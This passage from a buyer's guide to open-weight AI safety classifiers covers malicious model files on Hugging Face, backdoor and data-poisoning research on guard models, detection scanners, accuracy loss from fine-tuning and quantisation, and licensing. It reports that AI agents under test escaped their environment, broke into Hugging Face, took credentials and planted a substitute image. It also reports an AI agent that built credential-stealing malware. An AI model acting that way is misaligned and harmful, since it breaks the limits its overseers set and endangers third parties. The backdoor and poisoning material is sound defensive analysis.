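A generative guard's template can carry an attack too, because it is a small program that the serving software runs on every request. In GGUF, the format of QuantFactory's copy of Qwen3Guard, the template is inside the model file. In other common formats it is a separate file, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security project Malspark. Most software runs templates in a restricted environment where they can't take over the machine directly, but an altered template can still add instructions that the user never sees. In a guard, these could change the verdicts even if every parameter is genuine.

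Loading software can have flaws that let a file run code when it should only supply data. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code this way on a Hugging Face server that processed uploaded datasets, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face has since closed the two routes involved. A buyer can't inspect every library for such flaws, so it should install updates promptly and assume that some flaws remain.

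One attacker combined three of these methods in a single model. On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The repository contained custom code, two pickle files with the same malicious program, and a template designed to escape its restrictions. JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent built the model. The agent published its own keys by testing the model on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it.

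Up-to-date software would have stopped part of this attack. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the library that runs most such models, blocks malicious pickle files of this kind by default. Hugging Face's standard library, `transformers`, would have contained the template, though some serving programs would not. Neither protection would have helped a buyer who had allowed custom code to run. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog knows of no victims.

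### How common are malicious models?

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, about one in 655,000. They came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads in total. Two contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote access, and the other three tried to make AI agents download and run a script. The attackers were offering "uncensored" language models rather than protection classifiers. Such models attract people who may not expect to find them on a company's official page.

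One in 655,000 is a poor estimate of the chance that a download is malicious, because attackers choose names that people search for, while many harmless repositories attract hardly any visitors. All five finds were GGUF files, and the tool that Düzgün describes looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in that format, so the count probably leaves out malicious custom code and pickle files. It also leaves out anything Hugging Face had already removed, such as the 13 repositories it had disabled two days earlier.

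The result of a check also depends on when it is done. The attacker behind the two Windows models changed their templates on the day of the scan. Earlier copies contained the hidden program but not the template that prompts the user to start it, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A buyer who inspected only the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong.

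Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove it from others. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Ollama, a popular source of models for home computers, still offered one of the files and listed 173 downloads of it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report, warned readers not to install that file.

The fake Qwen2 models reported in October had more than 32,000 downloads, about 13 times as many as Malspark's five, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, a Russian news report. Pluto Security, another security company, found 31 repositories from seven accounts that posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The malware ran only if the user had allowed custom code. The most popular repository contained no model, just a script that used the victim's server to mine cryptocurrency. Some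 versions also gave the attacker remote access. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

These download figures may also overstate the damage. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. But some victims were evidently real. The researchers saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed.

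None of the malicious models in these cases came from an established publisher's own account. The attackers used lookalike names, supposed test versions, converted copies and "uncensored" variants. HiddenLayer found a nearly identical malicious script in six more repositories, which another account had uploaded under names that included DeepSeek and Qwen. A buyer who downloads Qwen3Guard from Qwen's account therefore avoids the attacks that researchers have found on the hub, as long as no attacker can change the files in that account.

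### Did the July intrusion alter any hosted models?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of the hub's production workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

In its first disclosure, on July 16, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models. In a later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test, and that the intrusion did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages.

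The agents reached the company's source code, through which they could have affected everyone who uses its software. OpenAI reports that they changed one private repository and opened a draft proposal to adopt the change, but nobody merged or released it. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its code, and its published packages matched their expected digital fingerprints, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). However, noze notes that no independent investigator had yet confirmed this account. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the intruders could have had write access even if there was no unauthorised release.

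The evidence suggests that the agents altered no hosted models, and they had little reason to, since they were after test answers. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that suffered the intrusion and the company that caused it. A buyer who recorded the hashes of a classifier's files before July can check independently by downloading the same version again and comparing hashes. Without that record, the buyer has to rely on Hugging Face's findings.

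### What does each control prove?

| Control | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | The hub accepts that the account belongs to the named organisation | Somebody may have stolen access to the account |
| Exact commit | Later changes to the repository won't reach the buyer | The chosen version may already be malicious |
| File hash | The file is identical to the one that produced the published hash | The hash may come from the same attacker as the file |
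| Digital signature | Whoever controls the publisher's signing identity approved these exact files | The publisher may have signed bad files or lost control of the identity |
| Safetensors format | The parameter file has no place for code that runs on loading | Other files in the repository may be harmful |
| Custom code disabled | The library won't run the repository's Python files | A user may run a script by hand, or the library may have a flaw |
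| Scanning | The scanner recognised nothing dangerous | The malware may be new or well hidden |
| Isolated first load | The model did nothing suspicious while someone was watching | The malware may have detected the isolation |
| Internal mirror | Every product can load the copy that the buyer checked | The mirror may have stored the wrong file |

**A verified account** is worth insisting on because anyone can open an account in a name that resembles a company's. In one test, a researcher registered an unverified organisation account under a real company's name, and employees of that company joined it and uploaded private models. Verification would have exposed the impostor, but it doesn't stop someone with stolen credentials from uploading files under the owner's name. OpenAI reports that its agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts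 had write access.

**A commit** is a record of all the files in a repository at one moment, identified by a long code. A buyer who asks for a model only by name normally gets whatever its owner uploaded last. If the buyer puts the commit's code in the `revision` setting, the loading library fetches that version every time. A user who had done this for one of the two Windows models before November 26 would not have received the dangerous template, but would still have had the hidden program on disk.

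**A hash** is a file's digital fingerprint. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing a single bit produces a completely different code, and no practical way to make a second file that matches a given code is publicly known. Hashes can also identify bad files. KIberblick compared hashes to show, without downloading the model, that the file on Ollama was the same one in Malspark's analysis.

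Comparing a file with the hash listed beside it on the hub shows only that the file downloaded correctly. The files in the fake Privacy Filter repository would have passed that check. The comparison is better evidence that a file is genuine if the hash comes from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website or a record from months earlier.

**A digital signature** solves this problem by linking the hashes to an identity. The publisher signs the hashes with a secret key, and the buyer uses public information to check that this key produced the signature and that the files haven't changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports `model_signing`, a tool for signing whole models.

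IBM uses this tool for its Granite models. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, the buyer checks that the signature belongs to a particular IBM email identity. For Granite 5.0 and later, the buyer checks a certificate and compares its fingerprints with the ones on IBM's website. Checking the identity is essential because an attacker can put their own valid signature on a fake model.

IBM still describes model signing as experimental and warns that later updates may break it. It doesn't name Granite Guardian in these instructions, so a buyer of that classifier should look for a signature file and ask IBM if there isn't one. Even a valid signature wouldn't reveal a backdoor that somebody planted before IBM signed the model.

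**Safetensors** is a format that stores a short description of the parameters, followed by the parameters as plain numbers. Düzgün notes that its loader rejects a file with any data left over, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end, which is what happened with the two Windows models. Researchers showed in 2021 that an attacker can also hide a program in the parameters themselves, but it does nothing until other software extracts and runs it.

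A buyer who needs a GGUF or quantised copy can download the publisher's safetensors files and convert them in house. This takes more work than downloading a ready-made copy, but the buyer doesn't have to trust a stranger's conversion.

**Disabling custom code** would have stopped the fake Qwen2 campaign. It wouldn't have protected anyone who followed the instructions on the fake Privacy Filter's model card, because they ran the script themselves. If a classifier can't run without custom code, as with the Istanbul water utility's copy of Qwen3Guard, the buyer should have someone read the Python files first, and should pin the version of both the files and the model. If nobody in the organisation can review the code, it is safer to choose a classifier that the standard library supports.

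**Scanning** failed in several of these cases. Hugging Face displays results from outside scanners, including those of Protect AI and JFrog, which look for known malware and dangerous file formats. The scanners missed the harmful Python code in the most popular fake Qwen2 repository. When researchers found the March fake, every scanner had either reported no issue or not finished. The second model in JFrog's November case also drew no warning. A warning is a good reason to stop, but a clean result adds little confidence, particularly for a repository only a few hours old.

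**An isolated first load** is better at limiting damage than at detecting malware. HiddenLayer found that the program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for signs of a virtual machine or analysis tools. It might therefore have done nothing during a test. One later version of the fake Qwen2 malware could escape from a container, a common way of separating programs that share a machine. A buyer should use a disposable virtual machine or a separate computer, with no network connection during the load and no stored passwords or keys, so that any malware has very little to steal.

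The same caution applies to the servers that run the classifier later. The malware in JFrog's case sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allowed traffic to Hugging Face would have let the data out. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. A server that loads the classifier from an internal copy doesn't need access to Hugging Face.

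**An internal mirror** is an organisation's own store of approved files. It keeps a checked version available if the publisher deletes the original or the hub changes hands. But a mirror that fetches files automatically can store a bad one under a trusted name. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents put a substitute software image in the company's internal mirror under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other system used the substitute. A buyer should check files before adding them to the mirror, and compare their hashes again whenever a server loads them.

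### One download from start to finish

Suppose the bank wants to test Granite Guardian 4.1 8B against three other classifiers. It should check all four models' files before the accuracy test, because that test puts the models on the same machine as real customer messages. Malicious code in a model's files could steal those messages even if the bank later rejected the model.

1. **Find the right repository.** The bank follows the download link on IBM's website instead of searching the hub, and confirms that the account is verified.

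2. **Read the file list.** An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a much smaller download needs an explanation. The bank looks for safetensors files and leaves out any pickle or Python files. If the model card tells users to run a script, the bank stops and asks IBM about it.

3. **Fix the version.** The bank writes down the full code of the commit and downloads that version to a separate machine.

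4. **Check the files against IBM's signature.** If the repository includes a signature, the bank verifies it and confirms that the identity is IBM's. IBM warns that the check requires the complete set of files, with nothing added or changed, so this comes before any conversion, and the bank should fetch even the files it plans to leave out (without opening them). If there is no signature, the bank asks IBM for the hashes. If IBM can't supply them, the bank compares the files with the hashes on the hub and records that it has only this weaker evidence.

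5. **Scan the files and read the template.** The template is short enough for an engineer to read. It should produce the prompt that IBM describes in its documentation, and the engineer should be able to explain any additional instructions.

6. **Load the model in isolation.** The bank disconnects the machine from the network, leaves custom code disabled and uses current versions of the loading software. It runs a few examples from IBM's documentation and watches for attempts to open a connection or start another program.

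7. **Store the approved copy.** The bank computes a hash for every file it is keeping and puts the files in its mirror, along with the commit, the hashes and the results of the checks. Both the accuracy test and the live product load the model from there. The engineers give the serving software the location of the stored files, because if they give it the model's name on the hub, it may download a newer version.

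The bank repeats all seven steps for each new version. If it quantises the model, it records new hashes for the result.

The bank should also compare the hashes in its mirror with those of newly discovered malicious files. As KIberblick points out, disabling a repository on a hub doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. If the bank finds a match and somebody has loaded the file, deleting the model isn't enough. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake Privacy Filter on Windows to isolate the machine, wipe it without logging in to anything first, and replace every password and key stored on it.

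## Can a genuine model still hide a flaw or lose its accuracy?

A genuine model can still hide a flaw or lose its accuracy. Even if IBM has signed the bank's copy of Granite Guardian, the signature doesn't show how the model behaves. If somebody had slipped poisoned examples into the training data without IBM noticing, IBM would still have signed the model. The bank can also make a sound model less accurate by training it further, quantising it or merging it with another.

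A malware scan doesn't rule out a hidden flaw either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model can also learn malicious behaviour in training. This behaviour is stored in the same parameters as the model's useful behaviour, so there is no separate code for a scan to find.

### What a backdoor does to a classifier

A backdoor makes a protection classifier give a chosen label to any message that contains a trigger, which could be a string of characters, a phrase or a topic. The classifier works normally on other messages. An attacker could use a backdoor to have messages with the trigger labeled "safe" whatever else they contain, or to have harmless messages on a chosen subject flagged.

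Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor because the attacker wants errors only where the trigger appears. As *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains, a model poisoned this way has a low error rate on both its training data and new, clean data.

If none of the 300 harmful messages in the bank's sample contains the trigger, a classifier could catch them all and still miss every harmful message that does contain it. Testing it on 30,000 more messages without the trigger wouldn't reveal the flaw.

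### How little poisoned data it takes

The best evidence on poisoned training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

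The number of poisoned examples, not their share, also mattered most when the researchers further trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, from which NVIDIA made its 8-billion-parameter guard. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger, behaved normally without it, and did about as well on standard tests as a model trained only on clean data.

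These results apply only partly to classifiers. A guard starts from its base model's parameters, so it could inherit a backdoor from the base. But Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives later safety training, and a guard is trained again after that. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A backdoor that makes a guard output gibberish would also do limited harm if the application blocks anything that gets an unreadable verdict.

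The result on further training is more worrying, because publishers make guards this way. If the result holds for labels as well as chat answers, a large training set offers little protection against poisoning. 250 poisoned items would make up 0.02% of Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million labelled items.

### Poisoned safety classifiers

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested protection classifiers directly. They studied a method in which a company collects jailbreaks that got past its classifier, generates variations of them and retrains the classifier on the results. After they poisoned 1% of 6,000 training items, Llama Guard 4 missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. With a different trigger, the poisoned version missed 87%, while a clean version missed 6%. Prompt Guard 2 was also vulnerable.

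The researchers could also cause false alarms. In one experiment, the poisoned Llama Guard 4 flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Across five such experiments, each targeting a different subject, the false-positive rate on the other subjects averaged only 4.7%. Unlike a secret trigger, this damage can show up when buyers test the model on their own traffic, if the sample includes the targeted subject.

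Huang and colleagues' results apply directly to two widely used classifiers, but they concern retraining and don't suggest that Meta's own releases contain a backdoor. They matter mainly to buyers who retrain a classifier on their users' messages, since outsiders then write part of the training data. Somebody should check those messages before training. When Huang and colleagues had a language model screen the collected jailbreaks, it missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones.

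All of this happened in laboratories, and no backdoored protection classifier has turned up in real use so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoored guard would pass the tests most buyers run, and a message that exploited it would look like an ordinary miss. Attackers may also seldom need a backdoor. In Young's test, an untampered Qwen3Guard caught only about a third of the new harmful prompts.

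### Can a scan find a backdoor?

Several backdoor detection methods from 2025 and 2026 have good results on general language models. They rely on side effects of the backdoor that a guard model may not show.

**BAIT** looks for backdoors that make a model produce one fixed sentence. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 harmless prompts and follows the most likely continuations. In a clean model, these should depend on the prompt, so BAIT flags a model if the same sentence follows with high probability every time. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.99 on 122 open-weight models, or one false alarm and one missed backdoor. BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested it on models they had poisoned themselves. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they report that it found between 43% and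 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family.

BAIT is poorly suited to generative guards. A guard's verdict is only a few tokens long, so there is no long sentence for BAIT to recover. A clean guard also gives the same verdict to nearly every harmless prompt, which BAIT might wrongly flag as a backdoor.

Shen and colleagues describe an older approach for classifiers with few labels that searches for a piece of text that pushes many inputs towards one label. The search is manageable with two labels. But classifiers that nobody has tampered with also have such weaknesses, so finding one wouldn't prove that anyone planted it.

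**Microsoft's scanner**, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, relies on poisoned models memorising the examples used to poison them. It makes the model generate text from an almost empty prompt under 510 different settings and collects the strings that recur. It then puts each string in front of ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough.

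The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to a certain kind of discussion of Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that backdoors tied to a topic are harder to find, though the paper didn't test the whole scanner and used one sampling setting instead of 510. The scanner is also designed for models that generate text, which rules out encoders such as Prompt Guard. Even on a generative guard, predictable output would be a weaker sign of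 a backdoor, because a guard's verdicts are always predictable.

**Comparing weights** can reveal a backdoor without any output from the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how further training changed a suspect model with how it changed clean models. The method flagged every backdoored model in the paper. At first it also flagged two of six clean models that had been trained at a different learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the parameters). After a correction, it flagged none of the six. A buyer would need several clean models made from the same base in a similar way, and for most guards only the publisher could supply them.

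**Feeding a model's output back to it** can reveal a backdoor without access to the model's parameters. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) did this repeatedly to see whether the model would generate its own trigger. The method found triggers in five of six models, with two false alarms in 1,185 runs on clean ones. It is unlikely to work on a guard model whose entire output is a label such as "safe".

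Backdoors triggered by the meaning of an input may be the hardest to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers when they already knew what behavior the backdoor caused. It is reasonable to assume this knowledge for a classifier, since an attacker would usually want the label "safe". Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | Main assumption |
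|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | All but one in a test of 122 models; 43–92% in a later test | One clean model | The backdoor produces one fixed sentence |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | The trigger has fixed wording, and the model has memorised it |
| Weight comparison (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | All in the paper | 2 of 6 clean models at another learning rate; 0 of 6 after correction | The buyer has comparable clean models |
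| Output loops (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*) | In 5 of 6 models | 2 in 1,185 clean runs | The model's own text can lead to the trigger |

None of these studies reports results for a protection classifier. A buyer with a generative guard and spare engineering time could try Microsoft's scanner and should investigate anything it finds, but a clean result would offer little assurance. Microsoft recommends the scanner as only one part of a wider defence.

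A buyer can't count on further training to remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one.

A second classifier is probably a better use of the money if it comes from another publisher and has a different base model and training data, because a trigger planted in one is then unlikely to work on the other. The bank can also have staff read messages that one classifier flags and the other scores as almost certainly safe. Most of these disagreements will be ordinary mistakes, but several misses that share an odd feature would deserve a closer look.

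### Harmless training that does harm

A classifier can also get worse without an attacker. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, gave three guards further training on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. They then counted how often each guard refused 20 harmful prompts:

| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after |
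|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% |

The researchers conclude that harmless training can destroy a guard model's ability to recognise harm, but their measure doesn't support such a strong claim. They searched the output for keywords that signal a refusal, whereas a guard model outputs a label. Before any extra training, Llama Guard 3 "refused" only 5% of the prompts and 90% of its outputs counted as ambiguous, so the keyword search evidently missed its labels. The rise in its refusal rate from 5% to 15% is a change of only two answers, because the test used 20 prompts.

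The fall in Granite Guardian's score is too large to be chance. Every one of its outputs became ambiguous, and the measured distance between its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero. The researchers believe the guard lost the ability to tell the two apart, but the training run could instead have broken the model altogether. Either way, the guard would have been useless. When the same training included a penalty for changing the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts, the guard refused 75%.

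The choice of training data probably matters a great deal. The Alpaca dataset trains a model to answer requests, and few buyers would train a classifier on it. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmless further training made chat models more compliant without impairing their recognition of harm. If guard models behave similarly, some of their apparent loss of accuracy may come from going back to answering requests instead of classifying them.

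Training on relevant examples can teach a guard model new rules without making it forget the old ones. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes how one such model, BabelGuard-7B, learned one set of rules and then a second. Afterwards, its F1 score on users' requests was 0.97 for both sets, and its score on responses was 0.66 for the old rules and 0.67 for the new. These figures don't include its score on the old rules before the update, so they can't rule out a small loss of accuracy. BabelGuard-7B also receives the relevant rules with each request, so it has less to remember than a classifier with a fixed policy.

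### Quantising and merging

Quantisation can improve some of a classifier's results and worsen others. Meta's 4-bit version of Llama Guard 3 1B did slightly better than the original in English. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* also reports that its F1 score was as high or higher in five of eight other languages, and lower in the other three. A buyer who chose the 4-bit version for its English results could therefore lose accuracy for customers who use one of those three languages.

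Studies of general models show that the effect of quantisation on safety depends heavily on the method. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma 7B responded safely to 92.9% of harmful English prompts before quantisation. Four methods left the figure between 92.4% and 93.7%, but with a fifth, 99.8% of the responses were invalid. A buyer would notice that failure at once, but could more easily miss the paper's result for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, where one method lowered safe responses from 83.3% to 80.6%.

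Storing parameters at 8 bits is usually safer than at 4. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) broadly recommends one 8-bit method, but found that 4-bit storage cut a medical safety score by as much as 28.3%. The model that best kept its performance on one set of medical questions at 4 bits had the largest loss of safety, so a buyer can't check a quantised guard by asking it general questions. The study tested general and medical models that answer users, and the size of the loss may be different for classifiers.

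Merging combines the parameters of several models, for instance by averaging them. Mistral used it to make Shieldstral. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) reports that searching for good combinations further improved its small guardrail classifiers. The finished classifiers beat the Llama Guard models by 29.9 F1 points, but that figure also includes the effect of specialised training, so it doesn't show how much merging contributed. The researchers also searched for combinations that worked, so their results are little evidence of how well an untested merge would perform.

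### Changed weights make a new model

A test result applies only to the exact set of weights tested. The evidence offers no reliable way to predict how changing them will affect the result, so **a buyer should treat a model with changed weights as a new model and test it again before using it.** This applies to the publisher's updates as well as the buyer's own training, quantisation and merging.

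Even small changes to a classifier need testing. NVIDIA turned a chat model into a guard by adding a tiny set of parameters. A small add-on file can completely change a classifier's behaviour while the hash of the main file stays the same, so the bank should record the hashes of both files and test them together.

Retesting takes much less work than the first test because the bank already has its labelled messages. It should run the old and new versions on the same messages and look at the verdicts that changed, since the totals may not show them. Suppose each version catches 240 of 300 harmful messages, but the new one misses 20 that the old one caught and catches 20 that the old one missed. Recall is 80% for both, but if 15 of the 20 new misses are in Turkish, the bank has a problem affecting its Turkish-speaking customers that the overall figure doesn't show. The bank should also count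 unreadable outputs and choose the threshold again. It should keep the old version until the new one has passed, so that it can switch back.

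## What do licence, country of origin and continued support change?

A licence can rule out a classifier before anyone tests it. A bank based in the EU, for example, has no right to use Llama Guard 4. Continued support determines who has to deal with flaws found later. Country of origin matters most to buyers who handle political text or work for a government. The buyer stays legally responsible for the product it runs, whichever classifier it chooses.

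### What the licences allow

OpenAI, Qwen and Mistral released their classifiers under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notices and mark the files they change. OpenAI's classifiers are also subject to a usage policy, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), though the policy requires little more than obeying the law. Meta and Google wrote their own terms, which contain more conditions.

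| Classifier | Licence | Commercial use and changes | Access | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, Shieldstral, Granite Guardian | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Open download | None in the licence |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Allowed | Open download | Obey the law |
| WildGuard | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Accept AI2's guidelines | AI2's guidelines on responsible use |
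| Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2 | Llama 4 Community License | Allowed, but the very largest companies need Meta's permission | Request access and accept the terms | Meta's list of banned uses; EU companies can't use Llama Guard 4 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | NVIDIA's open model licence and the Llama 3.1 Community License | Allowed, with the same exception | Open download | Meta's list of banned uses |
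| ShieldGemma | Gemma Terms of Use | Allowed | Accept the terms | Google's list of banned uses |

The exception for very large companies applies only to those that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, so it affects almost nobody. The EU restriction affects many more buyers, because Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence for multimodal models from any company with its principal place of business in the EU. This includes Llama Guard 4, which handles images as well as text. An American bank may still use that model in a product for European customers. An EU bank could use Llama Guard 3 8B or Prompt Guard 2, which handle only text.

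The Apache 2.0 licence is also irrevocable, so the bank could keep using its copy of Qwen3Guard even if Alibaba stopped supporting the model or deleted the original.

### How a base model's licence carries over

A classifier fine-tuned from a base model still contains most of that model, and its publisher can't grant rights that the base model's owner has kept. NVIDIA built Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 on Llama 3.1, so anyone who uses it must follow Meta's terms as well as NVIDIA's. Meta also requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama to start its name with "Llama". NVIDIA built Nemotron 3 Content Safety on Gemma 3, so Google's terms apply to it.

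A buyer can't rely on the licence label on a hub page. Someone could fine-tune Llama Guard 3 and label the result "Apache 2.0", but Meta's licence conditions would still apply. The buyer should trace the classifier back to its original base model and read the licence at each step.

Meta's naming rule covers models trained on Llama's outputs. If the bank trained a small encoder on Llama Guard's verdicts and gave it to another company, the encoder's name would have to start with "Llama". A publisher can also add restrictions that the base model didn't have. Meta built the larger Prompt Guard 2 on a multilingual Microsoft model with the permissive MIT licence, but released the classifier under its own, more restrictive terms.

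### Who still maintains each family?

IBM, NVIDIA, Mistral, Zentropi and Musubi released new classifiers in 2026. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard date from autumn 2025, Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 from April 2025, and WildGuard and the text version of ShieldGemma from 2024. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared the latest text-only guards of similar size from five publishers. Google's was ShieldGemma and Meta's was Llama Guard 3 8B, both from 2024.

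It is unclear whether Meta still supports Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. Researchers were still testing both in 2026, but that doesn't show that Meta would fix a flaw in them. A buyer should ask Meta and, without a clear answer, assume that Meta won't fix flaws.

An active publisher may fix a flaw only in its next model. Researchers reported a way to bypass Meta's first Prompt Guard soon after its release in July 2024. Meta released the second version, with a tokenizer modified to resist such attacks, nine months after the first, which remained vulnerable.

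A downloaded classifier is a fixed set of numbers on the buyer's own machine, so its flaws remain until someone updates it. If the bank has set its product to load one specific version, a corrected upload to the same repository won't reach that product. Qwen also points users to a hosted service on Alibaba Cloud that uses Qwen3Guard's technology, and Alibaba can update that service itself.

Open-weight models also rarely come with an end date for support. An abandoned classifier keeps returning verdicts, so its users may not notice that support has ended, as they would if a hosted service shut down. The bank should therefore schedule its own reviews, perhaps every six months, and review sooner if somebody publishes a bypass.

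### Reporting a weakness

Security teams track software flaws by CVE identifiers, which come from a public catalogue of known flaws and the product versions they affect. Flaws in software that loads models get these identifiers. For example, CVE-2025-32434 identifies a PyTorch flaw that lets a malicious model file run code.

A weakness in a classifier's weights seldom gets a CVE identifier. Every classifier misses some harmful messages, so it is hard to say which misses count as flaws, and there may be no corrected version to install. A backdoor planted in one release would fit the CVE catalogue better. Because few of these weaknesses are catalogued, the bank's vulnerability scanner could report no problems on a server whose classifier has a well-known bypass. One of the bank's engineers should follow the publisher's repository and search for new research on the model by name.

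Meta's acceptable-use policy directs security concerns to the company's bug-bounty site and gives a separate form for reporting harmful outputs. Qwen links to GitHub and a Discord server, which suit ordinary questions better than details of a working attack. A buyer considering a classifier from Qwen, OpenAI or IBM should ask for a private contact before it needs one, because a publisher that doesn't answer this question may not answer an urgent report either.

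### Replacing a classifier safely

A classifier's verdicts depend on its prompt template, threshold and serving software, and on the code that reads its answers. The bank should store the old versions of these with the old weights, because the weights alone won't restore the old behaviour.

After the new classifier passes the test on labelled messages, the bank should run both classifiers on live traffic but let only the old one block messages. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 100,000 messages a day. If the new classifier alone flags 700 of those and the old one alone flags 300, switching will add 400 flags a day. Staff can read 100 disagreements a day for two weeks to find out whether the extra flagged messages are actually harmful.

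The bank can then switch customers over in stages, as it would for a first launch, and go back to the old classifier if complaints double or unreadable verdicts become more common.

Switching back is riskier if the bank is replacing the classifier because of a published bypass, since the old model has the flaw that attackers know about. Until the new model has passed its tests, the bank could run both and flag whatever either one flags, though this would cause more false alarms. It could also temporarily stop the assistant from looking up payments.

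### Government restrictions on Chinese models

Some buyers avoid Qwen3Guard because its developer, Alibaba, is Chinese. Government restrictions on Chinese AI have mostly covered governments' own systems and particular companies. For example, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. In September 2026, NVIDIA warned that restrictions on Chinese-origin models could hurt its purchase of Hugging Face. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* calls these restrictions "potential".

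So a private bank can probably use Qwen3Guard in most countries. A company that sells to a government or a military should check its contracts first and have a tested replacement ready in case the rules change.

### Does Qwen3Guard flag too much political text?

There is direct evidence that a classifier's country of origin affects what it flags in at least one setting. Chu and colleagues, who work for the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, tested Qwen3Guard on 665 prompts based on Taiwanese sources. When they counted its "controversial" label as unsafe, it wrongly flagged 21 of the 532 harmless prompts, and 18 of those 21 were about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, written as if by Taiwan's president. Counting "controversial" as safe cut the false-positive rate to about a third of that level.

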